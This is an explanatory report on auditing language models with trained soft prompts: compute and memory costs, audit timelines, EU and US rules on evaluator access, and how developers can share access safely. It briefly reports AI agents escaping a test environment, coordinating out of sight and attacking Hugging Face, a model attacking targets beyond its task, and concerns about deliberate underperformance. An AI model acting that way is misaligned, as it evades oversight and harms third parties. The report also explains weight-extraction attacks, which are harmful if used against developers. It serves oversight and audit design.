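The 120 runs cover four prompt lengths with ten random starts each. The auditor runs each combination once with the real answers, once with shuffled answers and once on a reference model. A trillion weights is a realistic size. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the study behind Hugging Face's guide, says leading models have more. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the computation needed.

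With 100 cards, 12,800 card-hours take a little over five days. That is expensive for a small audit firm but trivial for a developer. Training a trillion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the whole set of audit runs would add less than 0.01% to that total.

Repeated training runs can easily take up most of the computing time. Goyal and colleagues used 2.4 card-hours to run the lie-detection transcripts through their four language models, then 458 card-hours to train 71,680 probes on the results.

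### Why memory is the harder limit

An auditor with slow hardware can let a long calculation run for weeks, but the hardware still has to hold the model. A 7-billion-weight model, at 14 gigabytes, fits on one card with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 such cards before they store a single activation. (Moving parts of the model in and out of slower storage is possible, but can make each run far slower.)

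Even running a model forward requires some spare memory. Goyal and colleagues ran their 24- and 27-billion-weight models on one 80-gigabyte GPU each and their 70- and 72-billion-weight models on two. With one set of transcripts, the 70-billion-weight Llama ran out of memory on two GPUs and needed a third.

Training a soft prompt takes more memory than running the model, because the computer has to keep activations from the forward run until the backward run has used them. *Make Pre-trained Model Reversible* (2023) lists three main uses of memory during training: the weights, the activations, and the gradients and running averages used by the update rule. With Adam, a common update rule, the gradients and running averages add three numbers for every number trained. Fine-tuning all of a 7-billion-weight model therefore needs 21 billion extra numbers, while training a soft prompt of 40,960 numbers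 needs 122,880.

Soft prompts save much less memory on activations, because the gradient still has to pass through the whole network, as *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation* (2024) notes. The prompt's extra positions also make every stored activation larger, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out, although the computer doesn't need to store the inputs to frozen linear layers.

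Long texts make this worse. *TokenSeek* (2026) estimates the activations in one layer, for a single text, as proportional to:

(attention heads × tokens²) + (tokens × embedding length)

For DeepSeek-V3, a large open model with 128 attention heads and embeddings of length 7,168, the formula gives about 2.2 billion numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens and about 2 million for one of 100 tokens. By comparison, a 7,168 by 7,168 weight matrix has about 51 million. Short questions about birthplaces therefore take few resources to audit, but long documents or records of an AI agent's work may take many more.

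Newer ways of computing attention avoid storing the largest term. The computer can also discard activations and recompute them during the backward run, which adds about one more forward run and raises the total from four operations per weight per token to six. Both techniques still require the computer to hold the weights. For a very large closed model, the practical solution is to use the developer's computers, which already hold it.

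### Days and people

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with EU law, says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only one week.

They say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually apply existing tests and find obvious problems, but lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. Auditing with soft prompts requires all three. Before the audit can start, the auditor has to connect to an unfamiliar system, check its gradients, find a learning rate that works and repeat failed runs.

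Deeper access can save some of this time, but Charnock and colleagues also note that evaluators typically need more time to use additional kinds of access. A team that has never used the developer's system may therefore gain little from a week of access to gradients.

A recent investigation had even less time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the incident, in which three researchers from the evaluation organisation METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. Their visit amounted to 18 person-days, whereas the same team would have 60 over 20 business days.

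The developer also has to provide staff. Charnock and colleagues warn that people experienced in setting up secure access may be scarce or busy, and suggest appointing a liaison and following standard procedures to shorten the negotiations. For a soft-prompt audit, the developer also needs an engineer who can set up the model to accept vectors and return gradients, because software for serving customers usually only runs the model forward.

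### A resource list for one unlearning audit

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on its customer records. A thousand customers ask for erasure, and the company says the model has unlearned their records, including random ten-digit account numbers. The auditor plans to train soft prompts on some customers' numbers and test whether the prompts make the model produce other customers' numbers.

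| Resource | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | 500 customers for training, 100 for deciding when to stop, 400 for the final test | Separating what the vectors store from what the model stores |
| The unlearned model | Embeddings in; gradients and token probabilities out | The audit itself |
| The model before unlearning | The same access | Checking that the search can find the numbers |
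| A copy unlearned by a method known to leave data behind | The same access | Checking that the search can find numbers that unlearning has merely hidden |
| A model fine-tuned again without the 1,000 customers | The same access | Showing what the search finds when the numbers are absent |
| Facts about the training data | A list of other files that contain the numbers | Ruling out sources that the company never claimed to remove |
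| Computing | 100 runs, about 750 card-hours, with at least three 80-gigabyte cards per copy of the model | Training the vectors |
| Time | 20 business days | Setting up, trial runs, main runs, repeats and the report |
| People | Two auditors, one of the company's engineers and a liaison | Running the audit and fixing the connection |

The numbers of people and runs are a judgement of what is reasonable. Of the 100 runs, 80 test four prompt lengths on each of the four models, with five random starts for each combination. The other 20 use shuffled account numbers on the unlearned model. With 32 examples of 100 tokens and 3,000 updates, each run takes about 7.5 card-hours by the earlier formula, so all 100 take about four days on eight cards. Trying three learning rates for every run would take about twelve days, so it makes sense to choose one rate first, using trial runs on the original model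 from before unlearning.

Making the retrained model takes little computing power here because the records were added during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning used 100 million tokens, repeating it takes about 120 card-hours. If the records had been in an original training set of 10 trillion tokens, retraining would take nearly 12 million card-hours, and the auditor would probably have to settle for an older model trained before the records existed.

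Before training any vectors, the auditor should try the least-likely-token test that recovered the deleted postcodes. If soft prompts then recover a few of the 400 test numbers from the unlearned model and none from the retrained one, the company's claim is false for those customers. If they recover none from the unlearned model but most of the numbers from the two models known to contain them, the auditor can say that this search would probably recover fewer than 0.75% of such records, because at a true rate of 0.75% or more, 400 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

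If the company can't supply everything, the retrained model is the easiest to do without in this case, because no model can guess a random ten-digit number. It would be essential for birthplaces or diagnoses, which a model can often guess. Either way, the auditor should insist on the model from before the unlearning, because without it a failed search would provide almost no evidence about the deletion.

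## Which of these kinds of access do present laws and agreements grant?

In the unlearning example, the company would have to give the auditor access to four versions of its model. It may not want to, so the audit can happen only if someone can require the company to give that access or the company agrees to it.

A duty to be audited may still let a developer choose the auditor and hand over only documents, whereas a right of access lets a particular body demand particular things, such as the weights. By October 2026, the EU had a right of access that covered the weights, while the main American state laws were about disclosure and audits.

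### The European Commission's power to open a model

The strongest right of access is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, lists two grounds on which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models, may evaluate a general-purpose model:

- to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information the AI Office has already requested isn't enough
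- to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists

The AI Office first has to consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can then request access and appoint independent experts to test the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

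The power station case could fall under the second ground, because the EU's Code of Practice counts large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a systemic risk. But the model also has to be powerful enough, and the Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The trillion-weight model in the earlier cost estimate is above this threshold, but a 70-billion-weight model trained on the same 10 trillion tokens is below it, at about 4 × 10²⁴. For the smaller model, the AI Office would probably have to use the first ground.

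Article 92 gives nothing to an auditor who works for a customer, a newspaper or a university. The Commission has to appoint the auditor.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could use these powers to enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### What the Commission can ask for

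Article 92 mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs, the connections through which programs use a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what those means can be. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

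This table places each item in the regulation's list on the access ladder. The last two columns are an interpretation, since the regulation does not use these terms.

| Named in Article 2 | Place on the ladder | Enough to train a soft prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Access through APIs | Text, and whatever else the interface offers | Only if it accepts embeddings and returns gradients |
| Internal access | Depends on the company's own tools | Probably, if the tools include training software |
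| Source code | None: it describes the calculation without the learned numbers | No |
| Model weights | Weights | Yes |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Depends on what the auditor may run there | Yes, if the auditor can run their own code |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during interaction with the model | Activations, and perhaps embeddings | Not without a way to calculate gradients |
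| All levels of access that employees have | Up to the weights | Yes, if any employees can train the model |

The regulation doesn't name input gradients, but the Commission can certainly get them if an auditor receives the weights and calculates them. It is less clear whether the Commission can demand gradients while the weights stay with the developer, which is the usual arrangement for a soft-prompt audit.

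A developer could argue that a gradient is not part of the system state, because a model doesn't calculate one when it answers a question. On this reading, the Commission may inspect the existing state but may not order an additional calculation.

This argument would probably fail. The list is open-ended, and employees who train models routinely calculate gradients. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Still, the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools and components it wants. If it asked only for API access, the experts might receive an ordinary text interface and have to wait for a second decision.

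The decision can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput, and a soft-prompt audit could depend on them. If the developer's computers take one minute to return each gradient, a run of 3,000 updates takes 50 hours. The 100 runs planned for the unlearning audit would then take about 208 days if the auditor had to do them one after another, compared with three and a half days at one second per gradient.

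The regulation sets no minimum length for the evaluation itself. The time limit in the decision is the developer's deadline for providing access.

### The Code of Practice mentions gradients

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the chapter of the EU's voluntary code that covers models with systemic risk. Its third appendix lists what developers will give the teams that test their models, including activations, gradients, the raw scores behind token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Developers are also to give outside evaluators adequate access on the same basis, along with information, time and computing power. The computing budget should allow repeated runs, which an auditor needs in order to try several random starts.

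This access looks like what a soft-prompt auditor wants, but the developer has to provide it only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the evaluator has to show that the test needs gradients.

The best argument for this access is probably in the same appendix, which commits developers to using state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities and to minimising the risk that the model hides them. An evaluator could say that typed questions alone don't meet this standard. The developer could answer that evaluators are expected under the Code to at least match the methods of likely attackers, and that attackers who can only type can't use soft prompts. That answer would be weaker if the developer planned to release the weights, or if someone might steal them, since attackers could then train soft prompts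 themselves. Attackers' methods are also a minimum under the Code, so the developer can't treat them as a limit.

The Code doesn't mention letting auditors supply their own embeddings. If a developer returned gradients and accepted only text, auditors could search for words more easily but couldn't use soft prompts. An evaluator could try to stretch the appendix's phrase "other technical details" to cover embeddings.

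The appendix is more helpful on which versions to test. The Code's definition of a model includes widely used versions and the most advanced versions with few or no safety measures. If the developer in the power station case removed the dangerous knowledge as a safety measure, the earlier version arguably counts as one with fewer measures. The auditor could then use it to check that the search works. That argument is harder to make for customer records, which a company deletes for privacy. The appendix does not require a developer to retrain a model without the disputed data to give the auditor a control.

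Under the Code, a developer can skip outside evaluation only if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer could not find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers also commit to giving enough outside evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release. They can provide it through an API, on their own premises, on dedicated hardware or by publishing the model. They also promise not to take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Independent researchers might qualify for this access more easily than for an appointment by the Commission, but a text-only API would apparently satisfy the commitment.

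No developer has to sign the Code. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it, and Meta declined, PPC Land reports. A developer that doesn't sign can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signing doesn't prove compliance, according to the Code's objectives as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition. An evaluator who is refused gradients could complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives the evaluator no power to demand them.

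### The industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of its regulation for comment in March 2026. BSA (2026), an association of business software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to most of the kinds of access listed in the draft. So did CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission from another technology industry association. The Commission kept every kind of access it had listed but changed some of the conditions.

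| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | What the industry wanted | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Included | No access for third parties (BSA) | Included |
| Hosting infrastructure | Included | Only what the developer owns or controls (BSA) | Included, without that limit |
| System state | Inspect and modify | Inspect only (BSA) | Inspect and modify, during interaction with the model |
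| Employee-level access | All levels | Remove it (BSA) | All levels, and access is "not limited to" these |
| Link to the purpose of the test | No test of necessity, according to BSA | Necessary and proportionate access (BSA) | Access appropriate to the objectives |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Disable and remove, where necessary | Keep them (both) | Disable, where necessary |
| Choice of experts | No formal way to object, according to CCIA Europe | A right to object (CCIA Europe) | Developers may submit reasoned observations |
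| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks (CCIA Europe) | At least 21 days |

#### Weights

BSA's most serious objection is about security. Governments increasingly expect developers to guard their weights closely, and BSA argues that forcing developers to give outsiders access contradicts this. It also warns that countries with weaker security or hostile intentions could cite the EU's rule to justify similar demands. In its view, the AI Office could achieve its aims through joint tests, secure environments in which the developer keeps the weights, or controlled API access with a log of the auditor's actions.

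Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, Uuk (2026) defends the Commission's list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. He argues that some systemic risks can't be found through an API alone, and cites a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an evaluation organisation. METR warned that its set-up was not robust to a model that deliberately underperformed, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results.

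The METR example supports deeper access, but not necessarily a copy of the weights. A soft-prompt audit through an API would fit BSA's own alternative quite well. BSA might still object, because gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model. But its objection to handing over weights is a better argument against fine-tuning on the auditor's own computers, and is no reason to refuse a soft-prompt audit.

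BSA also says that the Code of Practice doesn't require developers to give evaluators the weights, and cites the measure on monitoring after release. That measure lists several ways to provide access and doesn't require sharing the weights. But BSA doesn't mention that the appendix on testing names gradients and activations. Because it does, the Code isn't a good argument for limiting evaluators to text.

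#### Changing the system state

BSA wanted to delete "modify" because Article 92 is a power to evaluate models, not to intervene in them. It worried that the Commission or its experts might change how a live model behaves. The final text refers to modifying the state "during interaction with the model", which seems to mean the session under test, not the product other people use.

If the Commission could only inspect the model's state, its experts could read activations but couldn't use steering or prefix-tuning, or get the model to describe a soft prompt as Ramati and colleagues did. A soft prompt itself would be a borderline case. It changes only the input, but a developer could say that inserting vectors where the model expects words modifies the model's state.

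#### APIs first

CCIA Europe thinks the Commission should rely on documents where it can, use an API if those aren't enough, and treat other kinds of access separately because they expose trade secrets. It describes access to the model as a last resort. Article 92 supports this for compliance checks, which the AI Office can carry out only if the information it requested is insufficient, but sets no such condition for investigations of systemic risk.

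BSA made a related proposal that the Commission should always hold a structured dialogue with the developer before asking for access. Article 92 makes this dialogue optional, and the access rules in the final regulation don't change that. A dialogue would be useful before a soft-prompt audit, since the two sides have to agree on how to submit vectors and which losses the computers can calculate, but making it compulsory could give a developer a way to delay the test.

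#### Logs

Both associations object to switching off logs. CCIA Europe points out that developers need them for security and that the AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. BSA adds that without logs, a developer can't verify that the Commission used its access only for the stated purpose. BSA suggests that the developer and the Commission agree on a logging protocol.

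Uuk makes the opposite argument, that a developer that can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. The risk is greater with trained inputs than with a few typed questions, because the logs would contain all the training examples.

The final regulation lets the Commission require the developer to disable logs only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would allow a log that records when the experts connected and how much data they received, but not the content of their tests. The Code commits developers not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

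#### Who does the testing

CCIA Europe also worried that an expert who tests the models of several competitors could leak secrets from one to another. The regulation doesn't forbid experts from testing competitors' models, but it requires them to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider any contracts between an expert and AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

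That last rule could make it harder to find people for soft-prompt audits, because those with experience of training inputs on closed models may well have gained it by working for a developer. Uuk proposed letting people with recent ties to developers take part until August 2028, provided they gave up those ties during the appointment, and applying stricter rules afterwards. The final regulation has no such transition, but while it requires the Commission to take past contracts into account, it has no provision that they automatically disqualify anyone.

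Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions without safety measures, and for evaluation periods that match the complexity of the model. Neither is in the final article on access. The Commission can still ask for an earlier version if that version counts as a necessary element of the model, but the developer can dispute whether it does.

### High-risk systems and deleted records

Under a separate route in the AI Act, a private certification body (a "notified body") examines some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The European Commission's *Annex 7* page says the body is to have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant, but only as far as its task requires. This access is more than outside evaluators of chatbots usually get, and an auditor could use it to check the held-out examples and reference models.

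Under point 4.5 of the same annex, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. The parameters are the weights, so this access would allow the body to calculate input gradients, although the annex doesn't mention gradients. The body would have to explain why ordinary tests weren't enough. A failed search with typed questions, together with evidence that such searches often miss hidden abilities, might be a good reason.

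Few systems will take this route. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids, the route applies mainly to biometric systems. For most of the others, developers assess their own systems. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

None of this helps the woman who wants to know whether a chatbot has memorised her phone number. Article 92 is for checking compliance with the AI Act or investigating systemic risks, not for handling one person's erasure request. She would complain to a data protection authority instead. Under Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks and get access to a company's premises and data-processing equipment. That equipment could include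 the computers running the model, so the authority might be able to have a soft prompt trained there. But the article dates from 2016 and does not mention models, embeddings or gradients. A company could dispute whether "information" includes a number it would have to calculate for the audit.

### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must explain how they use third parties to assess those risks, and when they release a new model, they must report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that it involved none. The law doesn't give outside evaluators access to a model, let alone its gradients. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach, requiring developers to publish frameworks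 and report serious incidents to the state.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much this helps auditors use trained inputs depends on what they have to examine. They can check whether a company followed its published procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff, but they have to test the model to find out whether it still has an ability the company claims to have removed. A requirement for annual audits doesn't by itself determine which kind of audit the company must commission.

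Two other Californian bills dealt with who checks AI models. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A certifier could have required access to gradients, but a developer that objected could have looked for another certifier or gone without certification. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and created a way to report their misconduct. That might have made auditors more trustworthy, but it wouldn't have given them access to any models.

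The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still a proposal, so it gave nobody access. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord under which, according to the Associated Press, they will have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An external auditor of internal controls would probably examine how a company makes decisions, which is worth checking but doesn't require access to the model's gradients.

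### Access by agreement

Most outside testing of closed models before release depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024, the American government's testing centre, now called CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement didn't specify which of these kinds of access the agreements covered.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release. In September 2026, *The Next Web* reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests about computer security. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. An ordinary customer could not have run this test, because the filters would have interfered. The institute, however, needed only to send text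 to an unfiltered version of the model and read its output. An agreement can therefore be very useful even if it grants only the first kind of access on the ladder.

Developers promised access that month that could be deeper. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having third-party evaluators embedded in it, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. If the company permits it, embedded evaluators could use the same software as its researchers, which can already calculate gradients. Unlike a request from the Commission, however, such a pledge is not backed by the threat of a fine.

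#### METR at OpenAI

Negotiated access can be uneven. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, the three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, but could not query the main model.

They still found out a lot. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. These findings are about what the agents did and wrote at the time, and records are better evidence of that than any new test of the model.

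But records can't show how easily the same behaviour would recur. With access to the model, the researchers could have rerun parts of the incident with small changes. With embeddings and gradients, they could also have counted how many trained vectors it takes to make the model join such an attack, and compared that number with an older model's. For the main model, they were below the first step of the access ladder, although they had seen far more of the incident than a customer could.

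Agreeing on the questions in advance also has a drawback. If reading the messages had led the researchers to an eighth question, they would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to pursue it. But METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack. The Commission might not have been any faster, because it would have had to consult the board of member states, adopt a decision and give the company time to comply.

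### Where trained inputs fall through

| Law or agreement | Who gets access | When | Deepest access named | Input gradients | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | The Commission and experts it appoints | To check compliance or investigate systemic risk | Weights | By implication | A fine |
| Code of Practice, testing before release | Qualified outside evaluators | Unless an exception applies | Activations and gradients | "Gradients" by name, as appropriate | No power for the evaluator |
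| Code of Practice, monitoring after release | Outside evaluators the developer selects | After release | Several options, including an API | Not named | No power for the evaluator |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Notified bodies | Certification of some high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Weights, after other checks have failed | By implication | The body can withhold the certificate |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Investigations of personal data | Data-processing equipment | Not named | A fine |
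| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | – | None | No | – |
| White House accord | An external auditor | By voluntary commitment | None in press reports | No | Nothing enforceable |
| Pre-release agreements with CAISI and the UK institute | Government testers | Before and after release, by consent | Text without filters, in the Astra test | Not in the published accounts | No test |
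| METR at OpenAI | Three researchers | After an incident, by consent | Records, but no queries to the main model | No | No investigation |

The Commission can force a developer to give access to its model, but its regulation doesn't mention gradients, and an evaluator can't enforce the Code, which does. A developer could therefore refuse to give an outside evaluator gradients without breaking a specific rule, and the evaluator would have to persuade the AI Office to open its own case.

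None of these laws or agreements mentions letting auditors input their own embeddings, which they need to train a soft prompt even if they have gradients. This is probably an oversight, since people who write access rules tend to think about a model's outputs, such as probabilities and activations, and not about what an auditor may put in.

Present laws and agreements support deletion audits the least. The EU's most detailed access rules cover dangerous abilities, while claims that personal data has been deleted fall to authorities whose powers predate large language models. An auditor checking such a claim also needs a model that was never trained on the data, and none of the European provisions in the table explicitly requires a developer to train one.

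## How can a developer grant this access without giving the model away?

Suppose the developer in the power station case will accept an audit with soft prompts but worries that somebody could copy its model. Whoever has the weights can run the model without paying for it and without its filters. The developer can choose among five arrangements, listed here roughly from the least exposure to the most:

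| Arrangement | What leaves the developer's hands | What the auditor can verify | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the auditor's code | Finished vectors and test scores | That the controls came out as expected | That the code ran unchanged and on the right model |
| A remote interface accepts embeddings and returns losses and gradients | About 123 million gradient numbers per run | That the gradients fit the losses | Which model produced them |
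| The auditor works on the developer's premises | Whatever the auditor may carry out | The software, the settings and the files in use | That customers get the same files |
| The model runs in protected hardware | Only what an agreed program releases | A signed record of the program and weights that ran | The chip maker, and that customers get those weights |
| The auditor receives the weights | The whole model | Every calculation | That the copy matches the product |

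The place of protected hardware in this order is debatable, since a developer could combine it with any of the first three arrangements.

### Running the auditor's code

Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors write their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. For a soft-prompt audit, a small open model could serve as the mock.

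If the whole training loop runs on the developer's computers, the auditor doesn't need to receive the gradients. For ten vectors of length 4,096, these total about 123 million numbers over 3,000 updates. The auditor needs only the 40,960 numbers of the finished prompt, the test scores, and the 3,000 losses that show how training went.

But a learning rate that suits the mock may fail on the real model, and the auditor then has to wait for another run. A program that tries several rates automatically would avoid some of these delays. The auditor can also include a task that any working run should pass, such as repeating a phrase, and a task with a shuffled answer key, which should fail on held-out questions. These checks catch a broken set-up, but not a developer that ran the code on a different model. The developer can also read every example in the code.

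### Training through a remote interface

Researchers already run this kind of experiment on large open models they don't host. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a library, NNsight, and a shared computing service, NDIF. The researcher writes ordinary Python code, which NNsight turns into a description of the experiment and sends to NDIF. NDIF runs the experiment alongside the model and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The code can calculate gradients and contain whole training loops, and its intended uses include research on soft prompts like those Lester and colleagues introduced.

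The service's website, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20B among its models. Model size is therefore not an obstacle in principle, at least up to a few hundred billion weights. Network speed is not an obstacle either, because a gradient for ten vectors is only about 80 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and a connection of 60 megabytes per second can send that in just over a millisecond.

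NDIF hosts no closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The developers of the models it runs now have already released the weights, so secrecy matters much less for these models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the system while keeping their weights secret. A company with a closed model would need to strictly limit which values users can save, because otherwise an auditor could save the weights.

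In 2021, Anthropic described Garçon, an internal system that lets its researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs any code the researcher writes, so each user needs a separate copy of the model for safety. Running separate copies is expensive for a shared research service but reasonable for a single audit.

Some software for serving models to customers already accepts embeddings as input, which a soft prompt requires. According to vLLM's *prompt embeds* page, this widely used open-source program takes a prompt as a table of embeddings, one row per token, if the operator turns the option on. NVIDIA, whose own serving package builds on vLLM, warns that the embeddings must come from exactly the model being served. An auditor who sends a whole prompt as embeddings also needs the embeddings of the ordinary words in it.

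Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues class vLLM with systems that don't let users inspect a model's internals, so an auditor could use it to test finished vectors but would need different software to train them. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a design document from the group behind NDIF, sketches how training could work in a few lines of code. The user inserts new data into a model, calculates a loss and requests the gradient, all "without taking custody of the weights". The example uses an imaginary model with a trillion weights, so it shows the intended interface but isn't evidence of performance at that size.

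### On the premises, or with a copy

An auditor who works at the developer's offices can watch the model load, read the software and fix a failed run within minutes. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They also doubt that auditors are the most likely source of leaks, because developers regularly try to recruit their competitors' researchers, who know far more than auditors do.

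The developer can also limit how much data leaves the room. A trillion-weight model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, while a soft prompt takes up well under a megabyte. With a ten-megabyte limit, the auditor could take out a soft prompt but not the model's full weights, even if nobody inspected the files.

Giving the auditor a copy of the weights removes the auditor's doubts about the calculations, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal the weights from. The developer can't take the copy back and can only trust the auditor to delete it. A soft-prompt audit rarely justifies these risks, because the auditor can train the same vectors without a copy.

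### What outputs have given away

The best evidence that an interface can leak weights comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They attacked the last layer, which turns a model's final activations into a score for every token:

scores = W × g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h activations that reaches the last layer, and W is that layer's table of weights, with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. In a typical model h is about 4,000 and l is at least 32,000. Once an attacker has collected scores for more than h prompts, each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of prompts at which this starts reveals h, and the collected lists reveal W up to an unknown h × h mixing of its columns.

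No commercial interface returned all the scores, but some returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct every token's score by raising the scores of a few tokens at a time. They recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they recovered only h, and OpenAI confirmed the values. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

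In a 7-billion-weight model with h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this layer has about 131 million weights, under 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered.

An auditor could do the same thing much more easily if the developer returned full token probabilities. In theory, slightly more than 4,096 prompts would be enough, and a single soft-prompt run with 32 sentences per update uses 96,000. But the developer has little reason to return the full probabilities, because most runs need only the average loss. Even when the auditor wants to match a reference model's probabilities, the developer can calculate the KL divergence and return that one number.

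### What gradients have given away

Gradients carry more information than outputs, and for simple models they give everything away. If a model just multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, its input gradient is the list of weights, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out. They extended this to networks with one hidden layer:

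f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each hidden unit i computes a weighted sum Aᵢ · x of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The model multiplies each unit's output by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. The input gradient is therefore the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are switched on. When a small change to the input switches one unit on or off, the gradient changes by plus or minus wᵢAᵢ. The attacker finds these jumps by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different gradients, and works out the signs at the end.

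For h hidden units and d inputs, this takes on the order of h log h gradients, whereas an attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d × h queries. The proof assumes that no unit's list of weights is a linear combination of the others'.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. The copy of a small image network needed 10 queries with gradients, or 1,000 without, to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. For two bigger image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the target was a VGG11.

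A 2026 review, *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday), covers 13 studies of copying models using gradients and other explanations. In one, an attacker who had no images of their own copied an image classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million without gradients. The review concludes that an interface can be nearly as informative as white-box access even if the weights stay hidden. However, all 13 studies tested attacks on models of images, tables or graphs, not language models.

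#### Do these results carry over to large language models?

Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why the older methods for rebuilding whole networks fail on commercial language models:

- The models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input.
- Their units mostly don't switch on and off as sharply as Milli and colleagues' do.
- They contain parts such as attention that the methods can't handle.
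- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network rebuilt so far.
- They return numbers with limited precision.

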